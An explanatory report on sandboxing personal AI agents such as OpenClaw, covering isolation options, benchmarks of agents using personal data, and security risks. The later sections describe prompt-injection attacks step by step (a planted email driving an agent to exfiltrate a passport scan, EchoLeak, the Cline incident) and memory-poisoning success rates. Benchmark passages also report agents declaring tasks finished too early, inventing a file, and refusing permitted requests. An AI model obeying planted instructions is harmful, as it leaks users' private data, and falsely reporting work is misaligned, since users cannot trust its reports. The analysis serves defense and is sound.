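# Sandboxed AI agents and access to personal data: what isolation protects and what it costs

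## What an AI agent is and what a sandbox restricts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions (searching the web, editing a file, sending an email) as well as answer questions. A personal agent works for one person, and much of what people want from it involves personal data such as their email, calendar, files, messages and payments, which also reveal a good deal about other people. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. People put agents in sandboxes because agents make mistakes and because outsiders can manipulate them through prompt injection, in which the model follows text planted in a web page or an email as if its user had written it. But the same restrictions take away information and authority that the agent needs for ordinary requests.

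Suppose a user wants an agent to sort several thousand unread emails. She installs it on a spare computer with no saved passwords and no link to her mailbox. Nothing on that machine matters to her, so the agent can do her little harm. She then asks it to archive the newsletters and flag anything that needs a reply, but it can't, because the mail is on her provider's server and the agent can't log in. It could draft filtering rules for her to enter by hand, but to sort the mail itself it needs access to her account. Once she grants that access, running the agent on a spare computer no longer protects her mail.

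That user is invented, but real users faced the same choice in January 2026. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), a blog's round-up of reactions to the agent now named OpenClaw, quotes Aaron Ng. He set up a Mac mini (Apple's small desktop computer) for the agent and gave it its own Apple, Gmail and GitHub accounts instead of access to his. An agent set up this way can send messages and sign up for services, but it can't see its owner's inbox. In the comments, one reader with many thousands of backlogged emails said help with email was the biggest appeal of such tools, but ruled out giving one free access to everything. Another asked how useful the agent could be in isolation, since the whole point seemed to be connecting it directly to everything.

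*Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses the same question about responsible use and concludes that the point is largely to have fun and learn. This seems a little too pessimistic. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) describes a cautious set-up with a dedicated user account without administrator rights, a gateway closed to outside connections, and no full disk access for reading iMessage. The agent still produced a searchable transcript, a summary and a list of themes from a link to a five-hour event recording. That task needed none of the user's private records because the recording was available by link, but sorting an inbox would require access to the user's email.

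### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published on November 24, 2025. It runs on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop, a spare Mac or a rented server, and the user talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw supplies the loop, the tools and the memory. The language model is separate and usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

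The software has had several names, which makes the early commentary confusing. Steinberger released it as Warelay, then renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. He changed the name to Moltbot on January 27, after Anthropic objected to its resemblance to the name of its model Claude, and to OpenClaw three days later.

An AI agent such as OpenClaw can do more on the host computer than a chatbot can. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) lists its abilities: reading and writing files, executing shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), calling system functions, writing and running code, and installing third-party extensions. The agent also keeps a memory between conversations. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term store of user preferences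 and accumulated knowledge alongside the record of recent conversations, so the agent's own files come to hold personal data even if the computer had none at the start.

The agent can also reach any accounts the user connects. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that people use the agent to send emails, summarize inboxes, manage calendars, and book and check into flights. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) says it is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life". MacSparky's *I Built the Perfect AI Robot. Then I Pulled the Plug* describes a few weeks of running an agent on a Mac mini with access to the owner's email, invoicing system and course platform, before he shut it down.

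Interest in OpenClaw grew very fast. When Steinberger announced the final name on the OpenClaw site, he counted over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main hosting service for open-source code, and 2 million visitors in one week. The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports 363,000 stars as of April 2026. Zheng and colleagues call it the most-starred project in GitHub's history, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) ranks it sixth as of May 2026, which is probably the safer ranking to use because it is dated. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so the counts are weak evidence of how many people run the agent and don't show how many have connected their email to it.

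### The agent loop

Pirch and colleagues take their definition of an agent from the software developer Simon Willison: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". They trace the loop through a request about a weather forecast. With the inbox as the example instead, it goes like this:

1. The user sends a request: "Which of this week's emails need a reply?" A component named the gateway receives it and checks that the sender has permission to talk to the agent. (A timer can also start the loop, with no message from the user at all.)
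2. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles a long text. It contains standing instructions, relevant memories, the recent conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and the request.
3. The runtime passes this text to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which here would be a structured request to search the mailbox for messages from the past seven days.
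4. The runtime parses the tool call, runs the tool, and appends the result to the text. The result in this case is the content of the emails.
5. The runtime passes the longer text back to the model, which outputs the next call, perhaps to open one long thread. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. The runtime then sends the answer back through the gateway.

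The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into actions, so a designer can have the runtime check or refuse an action. A drawback is that the emails end up in the same text as the user's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. If the model runs on a company's servers, every pass through step 3 also sends that company whatever the agent has read so far.

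A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder act on an account. The runtime uses credentials at two points. At step 3, it needs a key to pay for and use the model, and this key gives no access to the user's own records. At step 4, when it searches the mailbox, it attaches a token that the user granted earlier, which does give access to personal data. The mail server carries out the request because the token is valid, but it cannot check whether the user wanted this particular search.

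Where the token is stored depends on the design. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found that OpenClaw's configuration file contains every credential the agent uses. Pirch and colleagues note that in many such agents the model's commands, the tools and the file access all have the same level of trust, so an agent that can run shell commands may well be able to read its own keys. NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around an existing agent, stores credentials where the agent can't directly access them. This makes the token harder to steal but doesn't prevent misuse, because the model can still output a tool call that deletes mail, and the runtime will attach the token to it.

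An agent that controls the user's everyday browser can also act, without a stored token, on any site where the user is already logged in. Rahul Sood, quoted in the LessWrong essay, lists "Browser control with your logged-in sessions" among the agent's basic powers.

### Three restrictions under one word

People who call an agent sandboxed may mean any of three restrictions, and an agent can have one without the others.

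A sandbox can restrict where the agent's code runs. The code can run directly on the user's computer or inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. If an agent in a VM deletes every file it can find, it destroys the contents of the VM but not the files on the real computer. Using a separate physical machine or a rented server has much the same effect. Most of the early advice, including the advice to buy a Mac mini, was about this restriction.

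An agent's access to data and accounts depends on the files the user shares with it and the credentials the user gives it. This access is largely independent of where the code runs, because most email, calendars and documents are stored on a provider's servers, and a valid token works from a VM as well as from a laptop. The LessWrong essay quotes a user, Bruno F, who restricted both the agent's location and its access to data. He put it on a rented server and gave it web search, maps, its own calendar and Gmail account, and read-only access to his calendar.

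A firewall or an allowlist (a list of permitted addresses) can limit the agent's outward connections. If the model runs remotely, the list must at least include the model's address. Jim Gumbley of the consultancy Thoughtworks points out that each further entry makes the agent more useful but gives private data another possible way out, and that an agent restricted too tightly can't do anything useful. Filtering by address is also imprecise. Pirch and colleagues observe that one messaging platform's servers carry traffic to both harmless and malicious recipients, so they propose a second filter that limits which accounts the agent may contact.

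OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* uses "sandbox" only for where tools run. A separate tool policy determines which tools the agent may use, and a setting named "elevated" lets some commands run outside the sandbox. The sandbox can be off, on for every session, or on for every session except the main one. Another setting gives it no access, read-only access or full access to the agent's working folder. How much the sandbox protects a user therefore depends on the other settings. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, leaves the sandbox off by default. Pirch and colleagues rate OpenClaw's sandboxing as partial and its network filtering as absent. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw received the top rating for both.

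The table sets four common arrangements against the three restrictions.

| Set-up | Where the code runs | Data and accounts within reach | Where it can send things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated VM without accounts | Inside the VM | Whatever the user copies in, plus any websites the firewall permits | The model provider, plus any addresses the firewall permits |
| VM with accounts | Inside the VM | Everything the connected accounts hold, within the limits of each token | As above, plus anyone the accounts can message |
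| Agent limited to one folder | Often on the user's own computer | The files in that folder | Anywhere, unless a separate network rule applies |
| Agent on the user's own computer | On the user's system, with the user's rights | The user's files, logged-in browser sessions and stored keys, plus connected accounts | Anywhere the computer can connect |

Real set-ups don't always fit a single row. Ng's Mac mini falls between the first two because it has accounts, but they hold little of his data. The folder limit fails if the agent can also run unrestricted shell commands, since it can then read files elsewhere on the disk. The last row appears to be common. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without a virtual machine, an isolated network or strict firewall rules. Those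 precautions restrict where the code runs and where it can send data. If a user adopted all of them but connected her main email account, the agent could still read and delete every message in it.

### Least privilege and confinement

In 1975, about fifty years before personal agents existed, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Pirch and colleagues apply the principle to agents with examples such as a weather extension, which should have no access to private email. A commenter on the Moltbot round-up suggested that an agent that files email should only have commands for moving messages between folders.

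The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A weather app does the same few things every day, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. But a user gives an agent its task in ordinary language, and the model picks the tools as it works. Pirch and colleagues stress that even OpenClaw's "skills", the written instructions that extend what it can do, don't fix which tools the agent will call. An agent also needs whatever access its task requires, however strict the permissions. The commenter's filing agent can't send or delete anything, but it has to read the mail to file it.

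The older problem is what a program does with data it does need. In 1973 Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure it doesn't pass the data to anyone else. Blocking the obvious routes, such as files and messages, isn't enough. Lampson pointed out that a program could encode information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the computer so that another program can read the pattern. An email agent has a much wider channel than either. The user wants it to send replies, and any reply can carry text from any message the agent has read. A firewall that permits connections to the mail server does not distinguish replies that leak something from those that don't.

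## What an agent cannot do without personal data

Connecting an agent to a user's accounts gives it facts about the user, evidence of the user's preferences, links between records in different places, authority to act, and notice when something changes. If the agent is isolated, the user can supply some of these by hand fairly easily, but others hardly at all.

### What access supplies

Facts are the easiest information for a user to supply by hand. The flight number, departure time and hotel price are each usually in a single record, and a user who knows where to look can copy them into the conversation.

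Preferences are harder because people rarely write them down. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test tasks for web agents, separates two sorts of request. "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday" depends on one past event, while "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" depends on a pattern across many browsing sessions. The user could name her favourite genre, but she may not know what percentage she usually tips, or which airline she tends to choose when the prices are close. An agent with her records could work these out.

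Some details that a request leaves out are not in any record. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple and Ohio State University test of phone agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a table at her usual restaurant tomorrow. Her past reservations show which restaurant she means but not how many people are coming tomorrow or when she wants to eat, so an agent with full access still has to ask.

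The links between a user's records are easy to overlook. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates one fictional user's computer, on which a single trip to Philadelphia leaves a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails, some browsing history and several chat messages. An agent that can read all of these can check whether they agree, for example whether the bank charges match the booking. If the user pastes in only the booking, the agent has nothing to check it against.

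Authority to act is separate from information and comes from a logged-in account or a token. An agent could know everything about a trip and still be unable to cancel it. If it has its own email address, it can write to the hotel, but it can't change a reservation that belongs to the user's account.

An agent that is notified of events can start work without being asked. Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, can run recurring tasks across Gmail, Drive and Calendar while the user's own device is switched off, according to Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*. Pasting information into a chat can't replace this, because a user who pastes in an airline's email about a new departure time already knows about the change.

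### One business trip at four levels of access

Suppose a user flies to Lisbon on Monday for two days of meetings and will pay for her hotel on arrival. She asks her agent to find the flight confirmation, check her calendar for conflicts, make sure her bank balance covers the hotel, and tell the hotel when she will arrive. After she booked, the airline moved the departure from two o'clock to five and told her in a second email.

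Without access to the user's data, the agent can look up the travel time from Lisbon airport to the hotel and draft an email with blanks for the dates, the booking number and the arrival time. The user still has to search her mailbox for the flight, compare the times with her calendar, check her balance, fill in the blanks and send the email, so the agent saves her only some typing and one web search.

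If she pastes in the flight confirmation, the week's calendar entries, her balance and the hotel's price, the agent can work out her arrival time, look for conflicts, subtract the price from her balance and write a complete email for her to send. But she still has to find the excerpts and know which ones matter. If she copies the original confirmation and misses the airline's second email, the email will give the hotel an arrival time three hours too early, and nothing in the pasted text will reveal the mistake.

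With read-only access to the user's email, calendar and bank account, the agent can do the searching for her. It can find both airline emails and use the later one. It can see that the return flight lands twenty minutes before a meeting, and that her rent will leave the account the day before she pays the hotel. She then sends the email herself, reschedules the meeting and moves money from her savings if she needs to. If the agent also checks the mailbox on a timer, it can warn her about the new departure time before she has thought about the hotel.

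An agent that can read a user's data and act on it can also send the email and reschedule the meeting. The user still has to answer questions her records don't settle, such as whether she would rather miss the meeting or take an earlier flight home. She may also have to approve each step. Shivam reports that Gemini Spark and Muse, Meta's personal agent, require approval for certain actions, such as sending emails or making purchases.

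For this trip, switching from pasted excerpts to read-only access probably saves the user the most effort, because most of the work is searching. Letting the agent act as well saves her one email, one calendar change and perhaps a transfer. The authority to act is worth much more for a job with thousands of small actions, such as sorting several thousand emails, because a read-only agent could decide where each one belongs but the user would have to move them herself.

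### How well agents use the records they can reach

Most tests of computer-using agents run on machines that hold no personal data. MyPCBench, which Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in June 2026, is meant to test agents on a machine that does. They built a Linux desktop with 17 web applications, already logged in, that imitate services such as Gmail, Slack, Chase, Uber and Airbnb. They filled it with the records of Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*. He has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events, 402 food-delivery orders and 10,746 visits to web pages.

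The researchers drew the tasks from 2,749 real use cases, anonymized and paraphrased, from the OpenClaw community's Discord server (a group chat service). They dropped near-duplicates, requests that needed an application outside the 17, and requests that no simulated computer could carry out, such as phoning the user's mother. They rewrote the rest to fit Michael Scott's records, which left 184 tasks. The table gives the average score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on each of the six types of task, with partial credit for unfinished work.

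| Task type | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.6, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded action | 64 | Send a colleague $100, after checking that she is in the contacts | 85.3% |
| Multi-step orchestration | 48 | Revive a fan club by finding recruits, drafting an invitation and booking a watch party | 76.6% |
| Cross-source reconciliation | 25 | Work out whether the credit card can cover two booked trips | 76.1% |
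| Aggregation and reporting | 23 | Rank the recipients of two months of payments in a spreadsheet | 81.9% |
| Personal lookup | 13 | Find the user's airline loyalty tier and miles | 83.8% |
| Pattern inference | 11 | Work out what the user usually tips on food delivery | 94.7% |

Of the 184 tasks, 112 are bounded actions or multi-step orchestration, which generally require the agent to change something as well as read it. A read-only agent could do the preparation for most of these tasks but not finish them.

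Each task has 3 to 13 criteria, and a second language model judges each criterion from the screenshots and the record of actions. The agent fully solves a task only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.1%, and GPT-5.5 29.3%. The weakest of the six models, a small version of the open-weight Qwen 3.5, fully solved 2.7%. These figures come from one run per task, so small differences between models mean little.

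Tasks that involved more applications were harder. Opus 4.6 fully solved 66% of the tasks that used one application but 36% (8 of 22) of those that used seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved one of those 22. Across all six models, agents most often failed a criterion because they declared themselves finished too early (354 cases) or never opened an application the task needed (323 cases). They failed because they invented personal data in only 31 cases. So the agents mostly failed to use records that were available to them, which suggests that better models will get more out of the same access. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and a newer one would probably score higher.

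*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find things in a person's files. The researchers interviewed more than 100 people, selected participants with rich and consistent file collections, and combined their files into three profiles: a student who makes videos, a legal executive and a financial analyst. Together, the profiles contain over 2,000 files, with 42.4 GB of documents, images, audio and video. Some of the 581 questions are about a fact, such as which course a set of lecture notes came from. Others, which the researchers call profiling, are about the person's habits or plans, such as what the user usually does each week for their health.

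The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 62.8% of the factual questions and 48.3% of the profiling questions correctly. Its factual score was 90.3% for the legal executive, whose files are mostly formal documents, but 31.2% for the student, whose files are full of photos and other people. On the health question, it found real health records but described the routine of the user's pet. A different agent, running GPT-5.2, invented a health journal and then reported that it couldn't open the file. Nearly all the individual profiling scores are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per profile, so the 48.3% is a fairly rough estimate.

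HippoCamp also shows why a comparison without the files would be useful. The GPT-5.2 agent answered some questions correctly without finding the files that contain the answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that it relied on general knowledge. If so, an isolated agent might also get some of these questions right, and part of the score does not depend on access to the files.

In *P-ContextBench*, published in October, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) test only what a model infers from the records, without requiring it to search for them. They generated 100 fictional people from US demographic data and gave each one a long simulated interview about their life. They extracted 10,088 facts from the interviews, then spread hints about these facts across chat messages and calendar entries. A diagnosis, for example, appears only as pharmacy pickups and recurring appointments. The model receives one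 person's complete logs and answers questions about them. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models tested.

| Question type | Cases | Average score | Full credit in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from one application | 662 | 94.8% | 84.9% |
| A fact from both applications | 662 | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Something that has changed over time | 663 | 72.9% | 30.8% |
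| A motive, value or habit | 1,360 | 74.5% | 32.4% |
| A request that conflicts with the person's circumstances | 1,463 | 64.2% | 4.8% |
| All cases | 4,810 | 75.5% | 34.7% |

Brown and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to a lack of reliability, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Sonnet's worst run scored 74.6% overall, less than a point below its average. The average also appears to include partial credit, while the last column requires a complete answer in every run, so leaving out the same required fact in all three runs would lower the last column much more than the average. Such omissions are common. Across the models, 81% of the failures on questions about change over time involved a missing fact about the person's current situation.

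Requests that conflict with a person's circumstances also support giving agents access to personal data. In one, the user says he feels fine this week and asks whether he can skip his pill for a couple of days. In another, a user with diabetes asks the agent to buy chocolate. An agent with no records can't tell that it should ask a question before buying the chocolate, so isolation can make its help less safe as well as less complete. But access doesn't reliably fix the problem, since Sonnet scored 64.2% on these cases. The models also refused some requests they should have carried out.

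These three benchmarks measure how much an agent can do once it has access to personal data, not what the average user loses by isolating it. Their designers chose tasks that depend on personal data, so an agent on an empty machine would fail nearly all of MyPCBench. The people who post use cases on the OpenClaw Discord are also likely to be more eager than most to connect their accounts. Even with access to every account, Opus left 45% of the MyPCBench tasks incomplete.

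### The same agent with and without personal context

An experimenter could directly measure what an agent loses without personal data by giving it the same requests twice, once with the user's data and once without. Several recent experiments come close to this design.

Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, wrote 480 tasks for three simulated websites: a shop, a discussion forum and a map. Each request leaves out one or two preferences that determine the right answer. A user might ask how long it takes to get from one university to another, for example, when the answer depends on whether she drives or cycles. The researchers ran six models with different amounts of information about the user. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six in three of these four conditions, were:

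| What the agent knows about the user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7% |
| Two past browsing sessions, retrieved automatically | 15.6% |
| A complete written profile | 68.3% |
| The preference that the task requires | 82.9% |

The large gap between 7.7% and 82.9% isn't an estimate for ordinary requests, because the researchers checked by hand that every task was ambiguous without the preference. Comparing the other rows is more informative. One relevant statement about the user helped far more than a search through her history. The history did contain the information, since human readers identified the right preference from it about 86% of the time. But the agent used a weak method, picking two sessions by similarity and having a small model summarize the screenshots.

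Ning and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a user's history in iPrefBench. Their 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 applications, and the agent receives the user's past activity as plain sentences, of which the full history has 3,051. Without any history, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was right on 35% of the choices that the history could settle. With the 50 most relevant events it was right on 63%, and the full history added nothing. This is probably the best estimate of what preferences alone contribute to an agent's work, though these tasks, too, deliberately leave things out. The baseline also favors isolation, because the agent with no history was still using a phone full of the user's data and could have looked up past orders in the applications.

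Results stopped improving after 50 events, even with sixty times as much history, so a small, well-chosen part of someone's records may provide most of the benefit. But those 50 events still have to be chosen, and the program that chose them in this experiment searched the whole history.

More history did not help with choices that only the user could settle, such as tomorrow's party size. It also reduced the share of necessary questions that the model asked about them from 33.6% to 21.2%. When instructed to raise open questions before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 53.8% of the tasks instead of 39.2%, but it asked 1.37 times per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of its requests for information were unnecessary. An isolated agent can also ask questions, so a user willing to answer could supply some of the information it lacks.

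*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), a related experiment from OpenAI, used more realistic material. The researchers collected 169 tasks, such as moving apartments and managing finances, from people who had done them in their own lives. Each contributor supplied past ChatGPT conversations and saved memories, with identifying details removed, along with any files and notes on other details that the task required. The researchers then ran one model with parts of this material missing. Removing the notes lowered its scores substantially, while removing the past conversations and memories had a much smaller effect. Moving the facts from the notes into the old conversations lowered the scores about as much as deleting the facts.

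The detailed results suggest that the model had difficulty searching. It met 55.8% of the criteria that depended on the notes alone, and 41.5% after the facts were moved into old conversations. It usually searched the conversations by keyword, so it could easily miss relevant remarks that used different words. The notes in LifeVal and the single stated preference in AdaptArena resemble the pasted excerpts in the Lisbon example. Both results suggest that a user who knows which details matter can do better by stating them than by connecting an archive for the agent to search. This advantage may shrink as agents get better at searching.

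In *PersonaLens* (2025), records of past interactions helped an assistant running on Claude 3 Sonnet more than the other user information tested, including profiles. The model is now several generations old and the test used simulated conversations, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

These experiments vary what the agent knows, but none removes its authority to act. Each task starts with a request, so the results don't measure the value of an agent noticing a changed flight without being asked. None of the experiments uses an ordinary mix of requests, many of which need no personal data. They show that the loss can be large when a request depends on unstated preferences, but they don't establish how much usefulness an isolated agent loses on average.

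### Requests that lose little in isolation

An agent without personal data can still research public information almost as well, provided that the sandbox permits web access. In an empty virtual machine, it can compare visa rules, summarize the literature on a disease or transcribe a public recording, as Cisco's cautiously configured OpenClaw did. HippoCamp's comparison with earlier benchmarks lists several that involve no user profile, such as BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions agents answer by searching the web. Agents can score highly on tests without personal data. Yang and colleagues cite 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer tasks on a machine without a real user's history. The later GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% on MyPCBench, but the tasks and the scoring differ too much to attribute the gap to personal data.

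Self-contained coding also requires little personal data. The user copies a project into the virtual machine, the agent edits the code and runs the tests there, and the user copies the result out. The project's files contain most of the information the agent needs, and it can use the tests to check its changes. The user still has to publish the code herself because that requires her credentials, but this is one step after what may be hours of work. Converting files, checking a calculation and explaining a tax rule also require little personal data. Isolation limits coding more if the program depends on a private database or the instructions are in a colleague's emails.

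Many requests fall between these and the inbox. Comparing laptops is public research, but choosing one depends on the user's budget and what she already owns. She can often state these in a sentence or two, and the AdaptArena results suggest this works well when she names the right preference. Planning a week of meals around her family's allergies is similar, since she almost certainly knows them. Finding out why her spending rose last month is different, because the answer is spread across hundreds of transactions and she may not know where to look.

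How much a person loses by isolating an agent therefore depends on what she wants done. A survey in LifeVal gives a rough idea of what people value. Yang and colleagues asked Americans how much they would have paid over 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with each of a long list of activities, and kept the answers of 1,826 people who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Scaled up to the whole country, the answers come to about $1.7 trillion a year. Household activities and services, which include managing money and arranging repairs, account for $505 billion, and education for $190 billion. A good deal of household administration depends on the user's own bills, accounts and appointments, while much homework help does not. But the categories don't cleanly separate tasks that need personal data from tasks that don't, since "financial management" covers both explaining how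 pensions work and paying an overdue bill. Yang and colleagues also told people to assume that the assistant knew their preferences perfectly and made no mistakes, so the amounts are not what anyone would pay for an agent that solves about half of such tasks.

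## How access to personal data exposes the user

The access that lets an agent check a bank balance or email a hotel also lets it leak the balance or email the wrong person. An outsider can manipulate the agent into doing this, or the agent can do it by mistake on an ordinary task. Most of the research is about manipulation, especially prompt injection.

### Why a model follows text it reads

The runtime puts an email into the same text as the user's request, so the model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this is the root of the problem. A model is useful because it follows instructions written in ordinary language, but it may also follow instructions in the email, and it can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide whether to follow it.

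Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation. The runtime can put markers around an email to show that it came from outside, and developers train models to give such text less authority. But the model still processes the markers and the email as one sequence, and the training only makes it less likely to follow instructions in the email. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a warning from Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI safety company Gray Swan, that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake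 for genuine instructions.

The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because users often want it to act on them. If a hotel asks guests to confirm their arrival time by Friday, a good agent would notice the request and deal with it. An attacker's request also arrives as text from someone other than the user, so the model has to infer from context whether the user would want it to comply.

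### From a hostile email to a private record

Suppose the user with the Lisbon trip has connected her email account and allowed the agent to send messages. An attacker who knows only her address sends her an email, which she may never open. It appears to be about a hotel booking but also contains text meant for the agent.

She then asks the agent to find her hotel confirmation. The agent searches the mailbox, the mail server returns the hostile email along with the real one, and the runtime appends both to the text. If the model treats the planted text as part of its task, its next tool call might search for a scan of her passport. After the runtime runs that search and appends the result, the model might output a call that emails the scan to an outside address. The mail server accepts each request because the runtime attaches her token. The agent may still give her the right confirmation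 afterwards, in which case she has no reason to check her sent mail.

The attacker didn't need the user's password or access to her computer. But for the attack to work, the agent had to retrieve the hostile email, the model had to follow its instructions through more than one step, and the outgoing message had to get past any filter or approval request. These conditions can differ between products, so an attack that works on one agent may fail on another that runs the same model.

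### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out the private data. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, but usually makes the agent less useful.

All three features are ordinary. Users connect private data because many requests depend on it. Any inbox, web page or shared document can contain untrusted content, and anyone who knows an email address can write to it. Stolen data can leave by routes other than email. Willison points out that it can leave through any web request a tool can make, even one that only loads an image, or through a link the user clicks. Connecting an email account with permission to send gives an agent all three features at once.

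Combining tools that seem harmless separately can also create the trifecta. Willison worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A calendar tool may hold private data and a web search tool may bring in hostile pages, and neither developer knows that the user has installed the other tool. Even a single tool can create the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read the user's private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and propose changes in public, which together gave an attacker a way to extract the private code.

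### Incidents in deployed products

Willison lists 17 cases in which researchers reported that this kind of data theft was possible in a real product, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's chatbot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He notes that no vendor can make such a fix when users combine tools themselves, as many OpenClaw users do. The list is good evidence that the attack works on commercial products, but weaker evidence of how often criminals use it, because most of the reports came from researchers looking for flaws.

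The Microsoft case, known as EchoLeak, resembles the hostile email in the Lisbon example. Copilot works with a company's emails and documents, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to extract data without any action by the user. Being careful about which emails they opened therefore wouldn't have protected users.

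According to Krebs on Security, the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, and anyone could start it by filing a report. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed one with an instruction hidden in the title, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Those owners had never used the bug-sorting agent, and many probably didn't know it existed.

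### Shell access and stored credentials

An agent that runs without a sandbox on the user's own computer can expose more than her mailbox. If it can execute shell commands with her permissions, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use it to read or delete any file she can, and to install other software. The attacker may also find stored credentials, such as access tokens. A stolen token usually works from the attacker's own computer until it expires or someone revokes it, so switching off the agent doesn't end the exposure.

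Attackers can sometimes get these credentials without any prompt injection. Owners control OpenClaw through a web page, and some have left that page open to the internet. O'Reilly, the security tester, wrote on X that an outsider who finds a misconfigured page can read every credential the agent uses and download months of private messages and attachments from all the connected services. The outsider can also send messages as the owner and filter or rewrite what the agent shows her. In a quick search, O'Reilly found hundreds of servers with the control page exposed.

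*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher count, over 220,000 deployed OpenClaw instances, and cites a news item whose headline describes them as exposed to the internet. An instance that outsiders can reach may still require a password, so this count and O'Reilly's probably measure different things.

### Skills and memory

OpenClaw users can download skills from a public repository, ClawHub. A skill contains a written description for the model and often a script that the computer runs. A malicious skill can therefore manipulate the model through the description or bypass it through the script. Krebs on Security reports that O'Reilly showed how easily an attacker could spread one through ClawHub. Others have found real malicious skills there, including 341 counted by the company Koi Security, according to Wang and colleagues.

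The agent's memory can prolong an attack. OpenClaw starts every session by loading files that contain its memory, its rules and a description of its owner, and it edits these files as it learns. If an attacker gets a false statement into one of them, the statement will affect later sessions even after the user has deleted the email or closed the conversation it came from.

In a study released in April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this on a live OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini and connected to a Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks, such as emailing out a passport scan or a psychiatric report, and six were damaging actions, such as permanently deleting recent emails or refunding every recent customer. They tried to bring about each outcome both with a clean agent and with one whose memory, identity files or skills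 they had poisoned. For most of the attacks, they planted the poison in one session and sent the triggering request in another.

The researchers tested each of the four models on 88 cases, 12 with a clean agent and 76 with a poisoned one, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The table gives the attack success rates.

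| State of the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Poisoned identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Poisoned skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

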